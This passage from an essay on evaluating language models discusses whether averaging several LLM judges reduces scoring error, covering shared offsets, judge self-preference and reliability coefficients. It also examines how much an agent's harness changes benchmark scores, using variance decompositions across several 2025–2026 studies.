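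These were inexpensive models from 2025. Boustanifar and Mansouri later rescored 250 calls with newer models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two companies' scores rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio and from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers. The correlation for sentiment was already 0.91 and hardly changed.

### Does averaging judges give a better score?

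If judges disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, and averaging their scores seems an obvious remedy. Whether it works depends on how much of their error they share. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error of an average over M judges then has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges reduces the error variance by a third, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. If all judges are too generous by the same amount, averaging does not reduce that error, and a variance decomposition cannot detect it because it creates no variance between judges.

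Such shared errors can be large. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges with three clinical experts on responses to 1,000 mental health conversations. On a five-point scale, the judges rated empathy higher than the experts did by 0.58, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.82 points. Averaging the judges would leave an error of 0.69 points. The four errors have a standard deviation of only 0.09 points, so an evaluator without the experts' ratings would conclude that the judges agree well on empathy. All four judges also overrated helpfulness, by 0.43 to 0.75 points.

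A shared offset matters less when the evaluator only needs a ranking. The judges ranked the models' empathy in roughly the same order as the experts, with consistency coefficients between 0.84 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For safety, the coefficients were between 0.26 and 0.69. One reason may be that the experts' average safety ratings for the models were all between 4.46 and 4.96, which left few differences for the judges to reproduce. Badawi and colleagues compared only nine models per judge, so all these coefficients are imprecise.

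Boustanifar and Mansouri make the same distinction between rankings and levels. They calculated two reliability coefficients for the average of their seven models, where σ²_T is the variance between texts, σ²_M between models and σ²_R the residual:

G = σ²_T / (σ²_T + σ²_R/7)

Φ = σ²_T / (σ²_T + σ²_M/7 + σ²_R/7)

G measures how reliably the average ranks the texts. Φ measures how reliable the average's absolute value is, given that another evaluator might choose seven different models. Over the 13 measures, G averaged 0.84 and was at least 0.80 for ten, while Φ averaged 0.72 and was at least 0.80 for five. Both coefficients count anything the models have in common as true signal, so a high value does not rule out an error that the models share.

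Averaging can also preserve a judge's preference for its own answers. On MT-Bench, the full panel in *CyclicJudge* rates GPT-5.2 above Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.72 to 8.61. The three judges other than these two models rate Claude higher, 8.88 to 8.81. GPT-5.2 gave itself 8.67 and Claude 7.91, and this difference is enough to put GPT-5.2 ahead in the panel's average. The gaps are small, and GPT-5.2's scores may be right, but only an outside standard could show whether they are. Zhu and colleagues use the panel's average as their reference, so their tests measure how well rotation reproduces the panel's scores, not whether those scores are correct.

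Averaging two judges' scores with equal weight gives a larger error variance than using the better judge alone if the weaker judge's error variance is more than three times as large, assuming their errors are independent and have no common offset. Judges differ a great deal in quality. With instructions in the language of the text, Gemma's scores for machine translations correlated with human ratings at 0.455, and Aya's at 0.219. When the prompt instead included an expert role, the correlations were 0.423 and 0.404, so an evaluator who wants to average these two judges should choose the prompt first.

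The best evidence for averaging is the improved agreement with human voters in Messing's Chatbot Arena study. Messing averaged over five wordings as well as three judges, so the gain cannot be attributed to the judges alone. Across four categories of question, the reduction in standard error and the gain in agreement had a rank correlation of 0.80, but four categories are too few to establish that lower variance generally improves agreement.

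Averaging judges therefore makes sense for reducing errors that differ between them, but it cannot replace human labels. With human labels for even a modest random sample of answers, an evaluator could estimate the panel's common offset and check whether a weak judge should stay on it. Human raters also make mistakes, and Badawi and colleagues treat their experts' ratings as a reference, not the truth.

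### How much the harness matters

The largest reported effects of changing an agent's harness are bigger than most of the effects of changing a prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a difference of nearly 48 points for a single model on a smaller version of the benchmark. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks and found differences of at most 8 points. The number of tokens used per solved task varied far more, by up to a factor of 40.

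None of these ranges can be converted into a Sobol' index, and the largest are extremes from many comparisons. Some studies publish scores for enough combinations of model and harness to calculate the indices. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports results for nine models, each run in two harnesses on 82 difficult tasks. One harness is Terminus-2, which gives the agent only a command line. The other is a commercial harness: OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini CLI for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Code for the rest. With equal weights, the choice between Terminus-2 and the commercial harness has a first-order index of 0.01 and a total-effect index of 0.07, compared with 0.93 and 0.99 for the choice of model.

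The harness matters little here partly because the models differ so much, with pass rates from 2.4% to 28.0%. It still has a large effect on some models, such as GPT-5.5, which solved 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. GLM 5.2 did slightly better in Terminus-2, but small differences like this may be noise, since each combination was run once on 82 tasks and a single task changes the pass rate by 1.2 percentage points.

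*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows across languages, gives a very different picture for models of similar ability:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% | 69.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

For these six scores, the harness has a first-order index of 0.52 and a total-effect index of 0.78, and the model's are 0.22 and 0.48. GLM-5.1 comes last in Claude Code and first in Codex. The two Claude models are unusually sensitive to the harness, so the harness's indices are probably higher than they would be for a broader selection of models. But they show how a study of models close in ability can find that the harness matters more than the model. *How good is your harness?* similarly found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as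 choosing the best model.

In the most complete experiment, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness's total effect, which includes its interaction with the model, accounted for about a quarter of the variance in average scores, with noise between runs counted separately. No harness was best for all models and tasks. The harnesses usually differed more in how often agents answered at all than in their scores on the questions answered in every harness.

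Unfinished tasks may explain other harness effects too. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the commercial harnesses cut the share of attempts that ran out of time from 42% to 26%. *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget per task closed the gap. This is an interaction between the harness and the task budget, and a study with a single budget would attribute the whole gap to the harness.

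A harness combines many choices, and few studies have separated them. Wang and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch off planning, summarising old context or direct access to tools. They changed one mechanism at a time, so they could not measure how the mechanisms interact.

Messing reanalyzed 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 trials of 17 models in six harnesses to test whether the leaderboard's order would hold in other harnesses. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared in the same randomly chosen harness, this interaction alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points. A 95% interval would extend almost 10 points either way.

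The leaderboard's published intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's overlap for all 16. This difference is only partly due to the interaction between model and harness. Messing's intervals also include variation from the sample of tasks, whereas the published ones reflect only variation between repeated runs. His intervals suit a reader who wants to know which model is better at command-line work in general. A developer who has already chosen a harness can leave out the interaction and compare the models in that harness.
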